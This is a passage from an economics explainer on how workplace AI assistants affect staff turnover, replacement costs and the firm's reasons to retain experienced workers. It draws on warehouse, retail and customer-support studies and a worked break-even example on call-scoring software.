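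Emanuel and Harrington raise the same concern about technology that simplifies tasks. In the warehouses they studied, workers chose where to store each box, which required knowing the layout and how full the shelves were. Each extra month of average experience at a warehouse was associated with 1.7% higher productivity. Software that told workers where to put every box would make much of that knowledge unnecessary and remove part of the reason to pay people enough to stay. The company also did relatively little monitoring, which is another reason to pay well in Shapiro and Stiglitz's theory.

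AI can cut replacement costs only so far. In the menswear shops, the newcomer's first days accounted for only about a fifth of lost sales. The loss in those days was just as large when the newcomer had already worked for the company or in the same department store, which suggests the team needed time to get used to a new colleague. An AI assistant that knows all the products wouldn't remove that loss, or the loss from running a shop a person short.

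### Why experienced workers may still be worth keeping

An assistant that learns from conversations needs examples of good ones. The customer-support tool learned partly from top performers' chats, so a skilled agent helped her colleagues as well as her own customers. If one agent's new solutions raised the output of 1,000 colleagues by 0.1%, they would be worth $40,000 a year at the output value used above, four times the cost of an ordinary departure.

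Brynjolfsson and colleagues worry that top agents may stop producing original solutions if they come to rely on the tool's suggestions, which would leave later versions of the tool with fewer to learn from. The researchers saw no decline during their study, but the company's products and customers' questions were fairly stable. They suggest firms may need to pay workers for contributing to the tool's training.

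However, a firm can keep what an agent has taught the software even after she leaves. Ekelhart, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *Expertise capture in workplace AI*, give the example of a worker who replaces a poor AI reply with an approved exception for a customer in hardship. The firm can save her correction as a model answer, use it to train the assistant and carry the result into the next version. If she leaves, she keeps her judgement but loses access to the assistant she helped to improve, while her employer goes on using it.

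Of her contributions, therefore, only the future ones give the firm a reason to retain her, and those matter most where products, rules or customers' problems keep changing. Workers may also respond by keeping their best ideas to themselves, as Ekelhart and colleagues point out. If an agent expects the firm to need her less once the tool has learned her methods, she has good reason not to correct the tool.

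Firms also need people who can take over when AI fails. In *Managing the Human Fallback*, Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026) present a theoretical model in which giving work to a person who is less productive than the AI lowers output today but maintains that person's skill for later. When workers can't change jobs, the firm gives the most practice to the least skilled, who have the most to learn. When they can, it may favour more skilled workers, who value jobs that build their skills and might leave one that doesn't. As AI becomes more reliable, the firm needs human backup less often, so this reason for keeping people may weaken.

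The theoretical paper *Practice Makes Perfect* (2026) draws a similar distinction between knowledge that people can write down, which AI competes with directly, and judgement gained through practice, which AI can make more valuable if the two work well together. Managers' expectations in the survey experiment *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) partly fit this. They expected AI to reduce hiring of experienced workers over the next two years, but by much less than hiring of beginners. If firms do hire fewer beginners, experienced staff will eventually become scarce and more expensive to replace.

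### What the firm gains and what the worker gains

The break-even rule counts only the employer's money, so it leaves out the harm to a worker who hates a tool but can't find another job. Suppose call-scoring software raises output by 2%, worth $800 per job, and agents dislike it as much as a pay cut of $1 an hour, or about $2,000 a year. If other jobs are scarce and the software adds only 0.05 departures per job, the added turnover costs the firm $500 per job. The firm still gains $300 per job, while each agent is $2,000 worse off. If other jobs are plentiful and the software adds 0.15 departures per job, the firm loses $700 per job and has a reason to drop the software.

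The warehouse study shows that a low quit rate can reflect either a better job or worse alternatives. At the same wage, monthly departures were 3.2 percentage points lower in areas with fewer warehouse jobs than average, probably because workers there had fewer places to go. But when the company raised pay, departures fell and staff became much more willing to recommend working there to a friend, which is good evidence that the job had improved.

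A higher quit rate can be just as ambiguous. If agents quit because an assistant has taught them skills that other firms pay for, they are better off, but their old employer has to replace them.
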